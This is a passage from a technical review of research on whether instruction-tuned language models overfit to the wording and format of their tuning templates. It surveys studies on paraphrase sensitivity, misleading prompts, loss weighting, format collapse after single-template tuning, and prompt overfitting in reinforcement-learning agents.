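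Worked examples removed most of the loss. With two examples, scrambling the words lowered performance by only 3.5 points, and the wrong definition with examples did as well as the right definition without examples. Sun and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction on MMLU. One worked example reduced the gap between seen and unseen instructions from 0.6 points to 0.2 for Flan-T5-3B and from 2.2 to 1.1 for Alpaca-7B. With examples, though, the results depended on which ones they chose. When they repeated the three-example test on Alpaca-7B with ten more random selections, the standard deviation rose from 3.9 to 5.8 points.

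Most of the alterations by Gu and colleagues change or destroy the meaning of the instruction, so they provide little evidence about paraphrases. Reordering the sentences usually preserves the meaning, and it lowered scores by 1.6 points. All the test tasks were also held out, so even the unaltered definitions were new to the models. In a test more relevant to tuning templates, Gu and colleagues tuned models only on the long definitions, then gave them short prompts of the kind people write for language models. Without worked examples, the models transferred poorly to these prompts. This suggests that the style of the tuning instructions matters, although the tasks in that test were new as well.

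### The same sentences posed as two tasks

*Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* kept the input sentences fixed and changed the task. Relation extraction means identifying how two people, places or organizations named in a sentence are connected. The study treats it as absent from the tuning of its six models, all of which had been tuned on question answering. One input sentence says that Richard Gage has been an active member of the American Institute of Architects for over 20 years. In the relation-extraction version, the model chooses from labels such as "per:employee_of". In the question-answering version, it chooses from lettered statements, one of which is that Gage is an employee of the institute.

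The models were given 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and each task had an original instruction and three paraphrases. The table shows how much lower each model scored on relation extraction than on question answering, in points of F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Model | TACRED | Re-TACRED | TACREV | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | −4.1 | 14.5 | −3.2 | 4.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 4.1 | 17.0 | 0.2 | 18.9 |
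| T0++ 11B | 6.4 | 15.5 | 6.4 | −15.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 6.5 | 24.2 | 6.6 | −5.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.1 | 2.0 | 12.4 | −0.7 |
| WizardLM-13B | 5.1 | 20.6 | 4.3 | −1.6 |

The unfamiliar task scored lower in 18 of 24 comparisons, often by more than any average drop Sun and colleagues found. The comparisons are not independent, though, because Re-TACRED and TACREV are corrected versions of TACRED. Flan-T5-3B scored higher on relation extraction with TACRED but 14.5 points lower with Re-TACRED, so the result depends heavily on how a dataset labels its sentences.

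The drop also has several possible causes, because switching from question answering to relation extraction changes the task name, the answer strings and the layout at once. The question-answering format comes from QA4RE, a method designed to improve language models' relation extraction. Models may do better with it because a full sentence such as "Gage is an employee of the institute" is easier to check against the text than a label. No base model was given the same test, so it is unclear how much easier the format is without any tuning.

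The paraphrases are better evidence about wording. Flan-T5-11B's scores varied little across the four question-answering instructions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1.3 points, and more across the relation-extraction instructions, with 2.4 to 3.8 points. All the paraphrases were new to the model, so it coped well with unfamiliar wordings of question answering, a familiar task. Scores were more stable for question answering than for relation extraction in 17 of 20 whole-dataset comparisons, which covered five sizes of Flan-T5 on the four datasets.

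### Is unfamiliarity the reason for the gap?

The students' instructions in the study by Sun and colleagues differed from the seen ones in other ways besides being new. The people who built the tuning collections had selected and checked their templates, while the students wrote theirs quickly and for particular tasks. Sun and colleagues let the students leave out any part of the input they considered a distraction and choose whether the model should answer with a letter or the full text of an option. An instruction that omits useful information or asks for an awkward kind of answer could lower accuracy even if the model had been tuned on it.

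The MMLU results are compatible with this explanation. For MMLU, the students wrote general question-answering instructions instead of task-specific ones, and the gap almost disappeared for four of the five models. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the instructions being closer to seen ones, but they may simply have been as good as the seen ones. The MMLU results don't show which explanation is right.

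Poor instructions plausibly explain the results on Winowhy, where all five models scored between 53% and 61% with the students' wordings, not far from the 50% expected from guessing on a binary task. On VitaminC, Flan-T5 and T0++ did as well with the students' instructions as with seen ones, so the instructions were clear enough, but the Alpaca models scored below chance. The drop must come from something particular to Alpaca, either its tuning data or its LLaMA base model. Accuracy below chance also suggests that the students' wordings led Alpaca towards particular wrong answers, which is a different failure from not understanding the question.

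The task designers knew their tasks well and presumably took more care than the students, but their instructions did no better than the students' for Flan-T5-11B and much worse for the 3B model. Seen instructions from similar tasks did better than both, so careless writing is less likely to explain the whole gap. This doesn't rule out selection, because Sun and colleagues picked the most similar seen instruction for each task by hand.

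Sun and colleagues do not report base-model accuracies on the two sets of instructions, and they did not tune a model on the students' instructions. Either control would help separate the difficulty of the instructions from the model's familiarity with them. A fully crossed experiment also varies which templates are paired with which tasks during tuning.

*How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?* (2022) comes closer to answering this question because it varied the tuning data and kept the tests the same. It compared a small T5 model tuned on one instruction per task with another tuned on several variants. The model tuned on several variants was robust when the test prompts lacked the task definition or the examples, or had the examples in a different order, while the other model was not. These changes affect what a prompt contains more than how it is worded, so the result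 supports the broader idea that narrow tuning makes a model fragile, but it doesn't measure the effect of paraphrase.

Later work has measured sensitivity to phrasing in other models without isolating the effect of unseen wordings. In *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos-Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues, 2024), doctors wrote prompts for medical tasks, and the performance of all seven models varied substantially with the phrasing. Models trained specifically on clinical text were more fragile than general ones. This is consistent with narrow training data making models fragile, but the clinical models differ from the general ones in more than the wording of their instructions. Sadrieh and Štefánik's 2026 experiments on newer models used held-out tasks, so they do not isolate unseen wordings either.

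## Do models learn the task or the template?

Instruction-tuned models do slightly worse on instructions they haven't seen, and the tuning objective may be part of the reason. As the if-question example showed, a model can reach a low loss by learning either the task or the wording.

### How a wording becomes a shortcut

When each dataset in a tuning collection has a single template, the template's wording also identifies the dataset. Telling 62 datasets apart takes only about six bits of information (log₂ 62 ≈ 6), and a phrase such as "is it also true that" is enough. Once the model has identified the dataset, it can lower its loss by using the permitted answers, the most common answer, or features of the input that tend to predict the label. This doesn't depend on what the phrase means, so a random code would work equally well.

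Shaib, Suriyakumar and Sagun (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that models learn to associate sentence structure with a subject area, and that this association can override a prompt's meaning. OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters did worse on questions about entities after training on synthetic data that contained such a link. The link was between grammar and subject area rather than between exact wording and dataset, but the shortcut is similar.

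A language model need not take the shortcut, because pretraining has already taught it a lot about paraphrase. A simplified model shows why this knowledge matters. The score for the right answer is *z* = *w* · *h*, where the vector *h* is the internal state that a prompt produces and *w* is a vector of adjustable weights. A training step on this prompt adds a small multiple of its state to the weights, Δ*w* = *c* *h*. The score for the same question in another wording, with state *h*′, then changes by *c* (*h* · *h*′).

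If both states have length 1, the new wording gets a share of the training step's benefit equal to their dot product, so it gets all of the benefit if the states are identical, 60% if the product is 0.6, and none if it is 0. Pretraining largely determines how similar the two states are. On this account, template overfitting is a matter of degree and should be weaker in models that are better at recognizing paraphrases. This is only an approximation, because real tuning changes the states too. Sun and colleagues also found only a weak link between distance and lost accuracy in Flan-T5.

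### Tuning without meaningful instructions

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng tested how much the meaning of the instructions contributes to tuning by removing it. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 others. For classification tasks, they reduced each definition to its list of labels. One definition, a paragraph on how to choose the sentence that makes a story implausible, became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with free-text answers, they deleted the definition.

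Models tuned and tested with these simplified definitions did almost as well as models tuned and tested with the originals, across training sets of 10 to 800 examples per task. The table shows the same comparison for other models. Classification scores are exact-match percentages, and free-text scores are Rouge-L.

| Model and test | Original definitions | Simplified definitions |
|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, tuned on T0's data, overall score | 61.9 | 60.7 |
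| LLaMA-7B, tuned, classification | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, tuned, free text | 48.8 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca-7B, tuned further, classification | 59.3 | 56.2 |
| Alpaca-7B, tuned further, free text | 48.7 | 45.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, not tuned further, classification | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, not tuned further, free text | 44.4 | 34.8 |

Models tuned with the simplified definitions lost at most about three points. Alpaca, given the simplified definitions without further tuning, lost nearly ten points on free-text tasks, so it was using the full definitions there.

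The T5 models also received two worked examples with each definition, and the LLaMA and Alpaca models received one, so they could have inferred much of the task from the examples. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that scrambling a definition hardly matters once a prompt contains examples. Worked examples can't explain the T0 result, because T0's prompts normally contain none.

Kung and Peng then kept the original definitions but gave each task a worked example whose answer had the right format and the wrong content. With up to 50 training examples per task, models tuned this way did almost as well as models tuned with correct worked examples. With 200, correct worked examples gave a slight advantage. Wrong worked examples in the test prompts lowered every model's score, mostly on analogy tasks, so the models did use worked examples at test time even though correct ones had added little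 during tuning.

To find the source of the gains from tuning, researchers compared the models with a baseline that picks a permitted label at random.

| Classification on held-out tasks | Answers in a permitted format | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| T5 before tuning | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5 tuned on one example per task | 97% | 43% |
| T5 tuned on 200 examples per task | not given | 52% |
| Random choice among the permitted labels | 100% | 42.6% |

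Tuning on one example per task raised exact match by about 30 points, but random guessing did as well as the tuned model. Kung and Peng infer that most of the gain may come from learning to answer in the right format. Even with 200 examples per task, random guessing would account for about three quarters of the gain.

The match does not prove that the tuned model was guessing, because two systems can reach the same average in different ways. Another test suggests that tuned models learn more than format. T0 scored 34.0% on these tasks, below the guessing baseline, because only 65% of its answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to those labels, it scored 51.3%, almost nine points above guessing. The same restriction raised their own model, tuned on ten examples per task, from 44.3% to 47.1%. Both models had learned something about the tasks, but less than their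 gains over an untuned model suggest.

These results are mixed evidence for template overfitting. They show that a model can get a low tuning loss and a good test score while making little use of the instruction's meaning, and the shortcut depends on this being possible. But if a model makes little use of the definition, rewording it should also have little effect.

### Misleading instructions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) studied this second possibility with more than 30 templates they wrote for natural language inference. Some contained the right question. Others contained a related but wrong question, such as whether the first sentence can be paraphrased as the second, or an unrelated one, such as whether the text is sports news. The rest either put an irrelevant remark between the two sentences or contained only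 the sentences.

They first tested T0 models on RTE without any worked examples. The three-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading questions as with proper ones. T0++, which was tuned on the most datasets, was the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind. But it still scored 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper instructions. Nearly all RTE sentences are grammatical, so a model that answered that question would almost always say yes and score about 53%. T0++ scored 72% when the template put a remark about Middle English inflections between the sentences.

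T0's tuning data contained no inference datasets or inference prompts, so all of these wordings were new to it. If T0++ had depended on familiar phrases, it should have done badly when the prompt was a remark about Middle English. It seems instead to have inferred the task from the two sentences and the choice between "yes" and "no". A similar explanation applies to Flan-T5, whose performance fell only slightly when it was given a wrong instruction taken from its tuning data.

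Webson and Pavlick also trained models on small numbers of RTE examples. At 11 billion parameters and 16 examples, T5 without instruction tuning did significantly better with proper instructions than with either kind of misleading question. For T0, the difference was significant only in the comparison with unrelated questions. Webson and Pavlick describe T0 as somewhat "too robust", meaning that instruction tuning had made it less sensitive to differences in wording that ought to matter.

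Answer words had a larger effect than templates. After training on 32 examples, ALBERT, a small model without instruction tuning, had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant implication than when "no" did. T0, which is instruction-tuned, also depended on answer words. It learned faster from an irrelevant question answered "yes" or "no" than from a proper one answered "cat" or "dog". Since ALBERT had the same preference, the templates used in instruction tuning can't be its only source.

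The evidence therefore supports two kinds of shallow learning. A model that links its behaviour to a phrase will fail when the phrase changes. One that infers the task from the layout of the input will handle any paraphrase, but it will also give the usual answer when the user asks for something different.

### When the tuning and test formats differ

Models lose much more performance when the whole format of a prompt changes. In *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) tuned a T5 model on the definitions and worked examples in Super-NaturalInstructions. They tested it on held-out tasks from four collections with other formats. CrossFit prompts, for example, are little more than keywords, such as "Summarize:". They tested the prompts as written, converted to the tuning format by fixed rules, and converted by GPT-3.5. The table shows exact match,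 in per cent, for a model tuned on definitions with correct worked examples.

| Test collection | As written | Converted by rules | Converted by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiversePrompt | 0.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 |
| FLAN | 11.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |
| CrossFit | 0.2 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| PromptSource | 6.6 | 27.3 | 29.2 |
| Average | 4.6 | 34.3 | 36.3 |

Conversion raised the average by about 30 points, but the familiar format may not explain all of the gain, because conversion also added information. For FLAN prompts, the rules left the definition blank and filled the examples field with randomly chosen training examples. These show the model what an answer looks like, which would help with an exact-match score whatever the model had seen in tuning. Rewording by GPT-3.5 added only two more points on average. Separating the effect of the format from that of the examples would require a test with the same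 examples in an unfamiliar layout.

Liang and colleagues also tuned a model on FLAN and tested it on Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. Exact match was 29.3% when GPT-3.5 converted the test prompts to FLAN's format, compared with 18.4% when the rules converted them. They reported no score for the original prompts, so we can't tell from this result how much the mismatch lowered performance.

Mixing formats within the tuning data did little harm. Models were tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions plus one of three other collections, then tested on Super-NaturalInstructions prompts. Converting the added data to the Super-NaturalInstructions format raised exact match only from 38.2% to 38.7%. In a smaller experiment that started from 20 tasks, conversion added 1.5 to 2.4 points. All of these runs included the test format in the tuning data, so a model that depends on familiar formats would also have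 done well.

### Training on the instruction as well as the answer

The usual tuning loss covers only the response, so the model isn't trained directly to predict the request. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) added the instruction text to the loss and tuned Llama-2-7B on seven fairly small datasets, including LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. With LIMA, this raised the average loss on the training responses from 1.37 to 1.45 but lowered it from 1.32 to 1.17 on responses from another collection, which indicates less overfitting.

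The models' answers to training instructions also overlapped less with the reference answers on all seven datasets, by 0.85 to 7 points of BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. On 18 standard language tasks, ordinary tuning had lowered the model's average score from 49.3 with every dataset. The added loss recovered 0.5 to 2.5 points.

The method helped most when the tuning set was small or had long instructions and short answers. This makes sense, because an answer of one or two words gives the model little to predict and is quickly memorized. But this is evidence of overfitting to answers rather than to templates. Shi and colleagues excluded fixed template tokens from the loss, and their benchmarks do not compare different wordings of the same request.

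The follow-up, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, does test reworded prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompt and response tokens separate loss weights from 0 to 1 and trained 525 models, one for each combination of 35 weightings, five base models and three datasets. Ordinary tuning never gave the best average score, and full weight on both parts was best in only 1 of the 15 combinations of base model and dataset. The best weighting gave an average relative gain of 6.55% over ordinary tuning. This overstates the gain a developer could expect, because the researchers picked each best weighting after seeing the benchmark results.

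Lowering the weight on response tokens consistently reduced sensitivity to prompt changes. This is compatible with overfitting to response patterns, but a simpler explanation is that learning less from the responses may keep a model closer to its base model, which was often less sensitive.

They also found that ordinary tuning made the prompts in the tuning data less probable under the model, although the loss didn't include them. The probability of the responses hardly changed for Gemma and Llama. The models had therefore not memorized the prompts as text, but they could still have overfit to the templates, since a model can respond to a phrase without being able to predict it.

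### Was the sensitivity there before tuning?

Another explanation is that prompt sensitivity comes from pretraining and tuning fails to remove it. If so, a base model should be at least as sensitive to wording as the model tuned from it. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the tuned model was more sensitive in many cases, but two studies from 2026 found that tuning usually makes models less sensitive.

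*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the inside of models instead of their answers, by measuring how combinations of words in a multiple-choice question affect the score of the correct option. For two words, the interaction is the score with both present, minus the scores with each word alone, plus the score with neither. The paper's index of prompt sensitivity is the average relative change in the strongest interactions when the template changes slightly.

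One question asked which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template barely affected the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" (0.62 to 0.61). But the same change reduced the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the correct answer to a wrong one. Across 50 open models, the instruct and chat versions were less sensitive on this index than the base versions.

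The index can also change when the answer doesn't. In the case studies, 60–80% of the strong interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer. The comparison is also weak evidence about paraphrase, because these small changes leave most of the wording unchanged. Developers usually train their chat models with more than supervised tuning, so the models' stability can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

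Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested Qwen3 models before and after tuning them to judge whether a passage answers a search query. The tuning used 10,000 query-passage pairs and one fixed instruction, and the tests used a set of paraphrases that did not include that instruction. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation, across paraphrases, of a score for how well the model ranks the top ten passages.

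Before tuning, the larger models were much less sensitive than the smaller ones. Tuning on a single instruction reduced sensitivity by 54–71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which suggests that narrow tuning does not always make a model fragile. But because the tuning data contained only one task, the models could have learned to judge relevance regardless of the instruction, which would also make their scores more stable.

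At 8 billion parameters, tuning caused no statistically clear change in sensitivity, but the outcome depended on which instruction Choi used for tuning. The difference in outcome between two instructions was statistically reliable and had the same direction in three training runs. Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically clear, and Mistral-7B did not follow the pattern.

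| Comparison | What changed in the prompt | Sensitivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Webson and Pavlick: T5 and T0 with 11 billion parameters | Proper instructions replaced by misleading ones | Lower |
| Chatterjee and colleagues: five base models, each tuned on three datasets | Spelling, wording or format | Often higher |
| Qin and colleagues: base and chat versions among 50 open models | Small template changes | Lower |
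| Choi: Qwen3 before and after tuning on one task | Paraphrased instructions | Lower at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, unclear at 8 billion |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things, and the scoring method can change a result even within one experiment. When Choi let Qwen3-8B write its answers freely on a product-search task, it seemed to become more sensitive to the prompt after tuning. The increase disappeared when he compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, even though over 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels.

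The small untuned models that Choi tested were sensitive to the prompt, which further supports the rival account, but tuning could still add to that sensitivity.

Other proposed causes don't require instruction tuning either. A prompt may be improbable under the model's training data, much as Wei and colleagues suggested. A small change in spelling or capitalization can move token boundaries, so the model receives a different sequence for what a reader sees as the same word. When two answers have nearly equal probabilities, a slight effect of wording can change which one comes first.

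### An experiment to separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about a pair of twin models. An experimenter would tune two copies of one base model on the same examples, one copy with template set A and the other with set B. Both copies, and the base model, would then answer the same new examples in both sets of templates. If *s*(A, B) is the score of the model tuned on A and tested on B, the advantage of familiar templates is

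familiarity effect = ½ [*s*(A, A) − *s*(A, B) + *s*(B, B) − *s*(B, A)]

Differences in difficulty between the template sets cancel out. If set A is 6 points easier for every model, this adds 6 to the first difference and subtracts 6 from the second. The invented scores below show what each explanation predicts, with the set A score first.

| Explanation | Base model | Tuned on A | Tuned on B | Familiarity effect |
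|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning ties the model to its templates | 50, 44 | 80, 66 | 72, 74 | 8 |
| Sensitivity comes from pretraining | 50, 44 | 80, 74 | 80, 74 | 0 |
| The tuned model no longer depends on wording | 50, 44 | 77, 77 | 77, 77 | 0 |

In the second row, both twins keep the base model's preference for set A. In the third row the preference is gone, but the scores don't show whether the models understand both wordings or ignore them. To find out, the experimenter could give them the same sentence pairs with a different question, such as whether both sentences mention a ship. A model that ignores the instruction would keep judging implication. Real results could also combine the first two rows, with a familiarity effect added to an existing preference.

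A model can learn to identify the dataset from the wording only if it trains on more than one dataset, so this shortcut needs a further test. One twin could train on inference examples phrased as questions and paraphrase examples phrased as commands, while the other trains on the reverse. The first twin would then be tested on an inference example phrased as a command. If it relied on the form of the request, it would check whether the two sentences mean the same thing instead of whether one implies the other, and would reject "the ferry sank" as a conclusion from "the ferry sank at night". This error would point to the shortcut more clearly than a general drop in accuracy, which could have many causes.

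No one appears to have run the full experiment. Liang and colleagues tuned models on two formats and tested in both directions, but they did not report how the FLAN-tuned model did on unconverted prompts, and the test tasks were also new. Choi came closer by tuning the same model on different instructions for the same task, but he tested every tuned model on the same unseen paraphrases, so his results don't show whether a model does better on its own tuning instruction. Two of his three instructions also included a strict definition of relevance that the third lacked, so the instructions differed in more than wording. Scoring each tuned model on every tuning instruction would provide the missing comparison without further training.

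## What happens when a model is tuned with a single template?

Developers often tune a model for one job and use the same prompt wording in every training example. A shop might tune a model on 5,000 customer emails, each followed by "Which department should handle this?" and the answer "billing", "delivery" or "returns". If template overfitting exists, it should be strongest here, because the wording never varies. The shop's software keeps sending the same question, so overfitting causes problems only when someone edits the prompt or reuses the model for other work.

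Tuning a model with a single template has had different effects across experiments. It can make the model almost useless for other tasks within a few hundred steps. When the task stayed the same and only the prompt's wording changed, agents trained by reinforcement learning lost up to about 30 points, while models tuned on simpler tasks lost little.

### Losing other tasks to the tuned answer format

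In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), Wang, Si and colleagues tuned mT5-XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on the inference dataset RTE, using a single template that asked whether the hypothesis was true or false. They then tested the model on eight other tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. The table shows some of the scores. ProMoT is their remedy, explained below.

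| Task | Measure | Before tuning | After ordinary tuning on RTE | After ProMoT on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the tuned task) | accuracy | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CB (inference) | accuracy | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| WiC (word meaning) | accuracy | 49.7 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | exact match | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| XSum (summarization) | ROUGE-2 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

After 300 steps of tuning on RTE, or nearly eight passes over its training data, the model answered 90% of TriviaQA questions with "True" or "False". When asked to summarize an article about a Grand Prix, it wrote "True". This collapse occurred on every other task tested except CB and WiC, which use the same kind of answer as RTE.

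Wang and colleagues call this format specialization and show that it happens first. They shuffled RTE's labels so that a model could learn only that answers are "True" or "False". At the start of tuning, the parameter changes computed from the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction as those from the real data (cosine similarity close to 1). After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

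Learning the format dominates early in tuning because it removes most of the loss. Suppose the untuned model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.1% each. Its loss on either answer is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. A model that has learned only the format and gives each word a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Learning the format therefore removes about 90% of the loss, leaving about 10% that learning to judge inference can remove.

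ProMoT is designed to store the format outside the model. The developer first freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable vectors placed before the input. The developer then freezes the soft prompt and tunes the model with it attached, removing the soft prompt for other tasks. The order of these stages matters, because training the soft prompt and the model together did not work and left TriviaQA at 0.8%.

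Adding a second task also helped. Tuning on RTE alone or on English-to-French translation alone brought TriviaQA below 0.2%, but ordinary tuning on both kept it at 15.8%, probably because a model with two answer formats has to use the prompt to choose between them. But XSum still fell to 0.4.

These results show that narrow tuning can make a model ignore its prompt, but they don't measure template overfitting, because none of the tests reworded the RTE question.

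### Agents trained with one prompt

The clearest evidence of lost performance on the tuned task comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning, the model becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward for success. This is not strictly instruction tuning, because there are no reference answers to copy, but the prompt template plays the same role.

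The experiments used two text environments. In TWC-Medium, the agent tidies a household, for example by choosing between "close fridge" and "take clean mug from dining table". In BabyAI-Text, it moves around a grid using six commands, such as "turn left". Each prompt contained the goal, the possible actions, the agent's observation and its inventory. Four versions of the prompt presented this information as a list, a reordered list, text in XML-like tags, and a paragraph.

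The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of two larger models in the household environment after training on the list alone.

| Model | List (trained) | Reordered list | Tags | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 90 | 72 | 75 | 79 |
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion parameters | 93 | 89 | 84 | 74 |

Smaller models showed larger drops in some cases. Switching from the list prompt to the paragraph prompt in the household environment, or to the tagged prompt in the grid environment, lowered success by more than 30%. In one example, a Flan-T5 agent given the tagged prompt alternated between two actions four times before finding the right ones.

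Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting, which they define as a model trained on one prompt doing significantly worse on at least one other. The table below gives success rates in per cent, averaged over all four prompts, and includes the untrained models for comparison.

| Environment and Flan-T5 size | Untrained | Trained on one prompt | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 78 million | 28 | 80 | 88 |
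| Household, 780 million | 38 | 83 | 87 |
| Grid, 78 million | 25 | 38 | 49 |
| Grid, 780 million | 41 | 63 | 85 |

Before training, the 780-million-parameter model did about equally well with all four prompts in both environments, with no statistically significant differences (*p* = 0.99). After training on one prompt, the same test showed significant differences in the household environment (*p* = 0.045) and the grid environment (*p* = 0.0015). The gap therefore arose during training, which makes it better evidence of template overfitting than a gap measured only after training.

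Most of the gain still carried over to the other prompts. In the household, the 780-million-parameter model exceeded 90% on the trained prompt, so it must have averaged between 77% and 81% on the other three. Starting from 38%, the untrained prompts improved roughly two-thirds to four-fifths as much as the trained one.

Training on all four prompts raised the average in every row, including by 22 points for the larger model in the grid. But the test used the same four prompts, so the gain could come from practice on each one. Aissi and colleagues also wrote a fifth prompt that no agent had seen, but report no results on it for the agents trained on a single prompt.

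They also compared the models' internal states. In the household, states for different situations written in the same prompt format had a cosine similarity above 0.99, while states for the same situation in different formats had only 0.38 to 0.55, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning hardly changed these figures, so it did not create the separation between formats. That separation may explain why training on one format transferred only partly, as in the simplified model of a training step described earlier.

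Their remedy was contrastive alignment, which pulls together the states of the same situation in different formats and pushes apart those of different situations. The agent was still trained to act with only the list, but the contrastive term used all four prompts. On the unseen fifth prompt, three models trained this way succeeded in 92%, 86% and 76% of cases, compared with 77%, 80% and 66% for models trained to act with all four. The advantage was smaller on the four original prompts, and in the grid the 780-million-parameter model did 3 points worse.

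### Tuned models that kept their gains

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, found no such loss in three small versions of GPT-2. They tuned each one to judge whether film reviews were positive, using a prompt that ended in "Sentiment:". The tuned models scored 82% to 87% on 200 test reviews. Accuracy stayed high when the prompt asked "What is the sentiment of this review?" or ended in "Label:". The untuned models had done much worse with the "Label:" version, whose worked examples used "good" and "bad" instead of "positive" and "negative".

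This test could easily miss a small effect. With 200 reviews, the standard error of an accuracy around 85% is about 2.5 points, similar to the average losses that Sun and colleagues found for unseen instructions. The test may also not have covered the change in answer words, because the tuned models appear to have been classifiers, which choose between two labels without generating text. If so, the "Label:" version differed from the training prompt in a single word.

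A much larger experiment also found little sensitivity to rewording. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to draw random numbers. The 1,988 training prompts covered 24 families of distributions. Each prompt named a distribution, gave its parameters, and asked for exactly one number from it, with nothing else in the answer.

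They then tested four versions of 18 prompts about unfamiliar distributions. One kept the training wording, another wrote the parameters in JSON, a third put an irrelevant sentence about the weather before the original prompt, and the last rephrased the request as a question. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from the correct ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The table shows this error for five models trained on sampled numbers.

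| Model | Untuned, range over the four versions | Tuned, training wording | Tuned, JSON | Tuned, weather sentence | Tuned, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.20–3.39 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.38–10.14 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.96–4.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.22–10.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.10–12.10 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

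For all 12 models, the worst result after tuning was better than the best result before it. In these five models, the average error on the three new prompt versions was only 1% to 13% higher than on the training wording. Template overfitting would raise error on new versions, but these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each score. Some individual versions raised error more. The JSON version raised the error of Qwen3-1.7B by half, although the question version lowered it.

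However, the new versions were fairly close to the original. The weather version contained the whole training prompt, and the JSON version kept its instruction words. Only the question was a real paraphrase, but it still named the distribution the same way and asked for only the number.

The same tuning sometimes damaged other abilities, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. On 100 grade-school math problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 62% to 3% after training on sampled numbers, while Qwen3-14B rose from 86% to 88%. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning discouraged the models from working through problems. A model can thus handle rewordings of its tuned task but lose the ability to do other tasks.

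Two further studies suggest that tuned models can be robust to prompt changes. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) tuned models with one default prompt to pick out relevant passages from texts. Most models still showed gains with two prompts that differed substantially in length and detail. Choi's work, described earlier, also suggests robustness, although its result for the largest Qwen3 model depended on the tuning instruction. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) examines that dependence with 21 equivalent training prompts.

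### What separates the cases

The studies that found little loss mostly tested milder changes of wording, which may partly explain the disagreement. But it is hard to rank prompts by their distance from the training prompt. LLaMA-7B lost 18 points when the list was reordered, which keeps nearly all its words, and lost less with the paragraph. By contrast, the 2.7-billion-parameter Flan-T5 lost 4 points from reordering and 19 from the paragraph. Aissi and colleagues and Baldelli and colleagues both varied the wording, but they used different tasks, so it is unclear from their results how much of the disagreement comes from wording.

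None of the four main studies clearly tested a change of answer words on its own. The agents chose from the same actions in every prompt, the sampling models always had to write a number, and Wang and colleagues changed the task along with the answer format. A shop model trained to write "billing" would plausibly do badly if a new prompt asked for "accounts", since it would tend to keep writing the old word, but these studies don't settle the question.

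Task difficulty is probably another factor. A film review usually shows whether its author liked the film, so a sentiment model can ignore the instruction without losing accuracy. An agent has to find its goal, its options and the state of the room in the prompt at every step, and small errors can add up. If a task takes ten correct decisions in a row, an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts if it is right 99% of the time, but in only 66% if it is right 96% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the effect when an agent can recover from a mistake, as the looping one did.

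Aissi and colleagues tested two environments, a grid and a household. Training on all four prompts instead of one added 22 points in the grid and 4 in the household for the 780-million-parameter model, and 11 and 8 points for the 78-million-parameter model. This fits the idea that single-prompt training hurts more on harder tasks, but the environments also differ in vocabulary, actions and the amount of exploration they require. No one compared an easy and a hard version of the same task after training.

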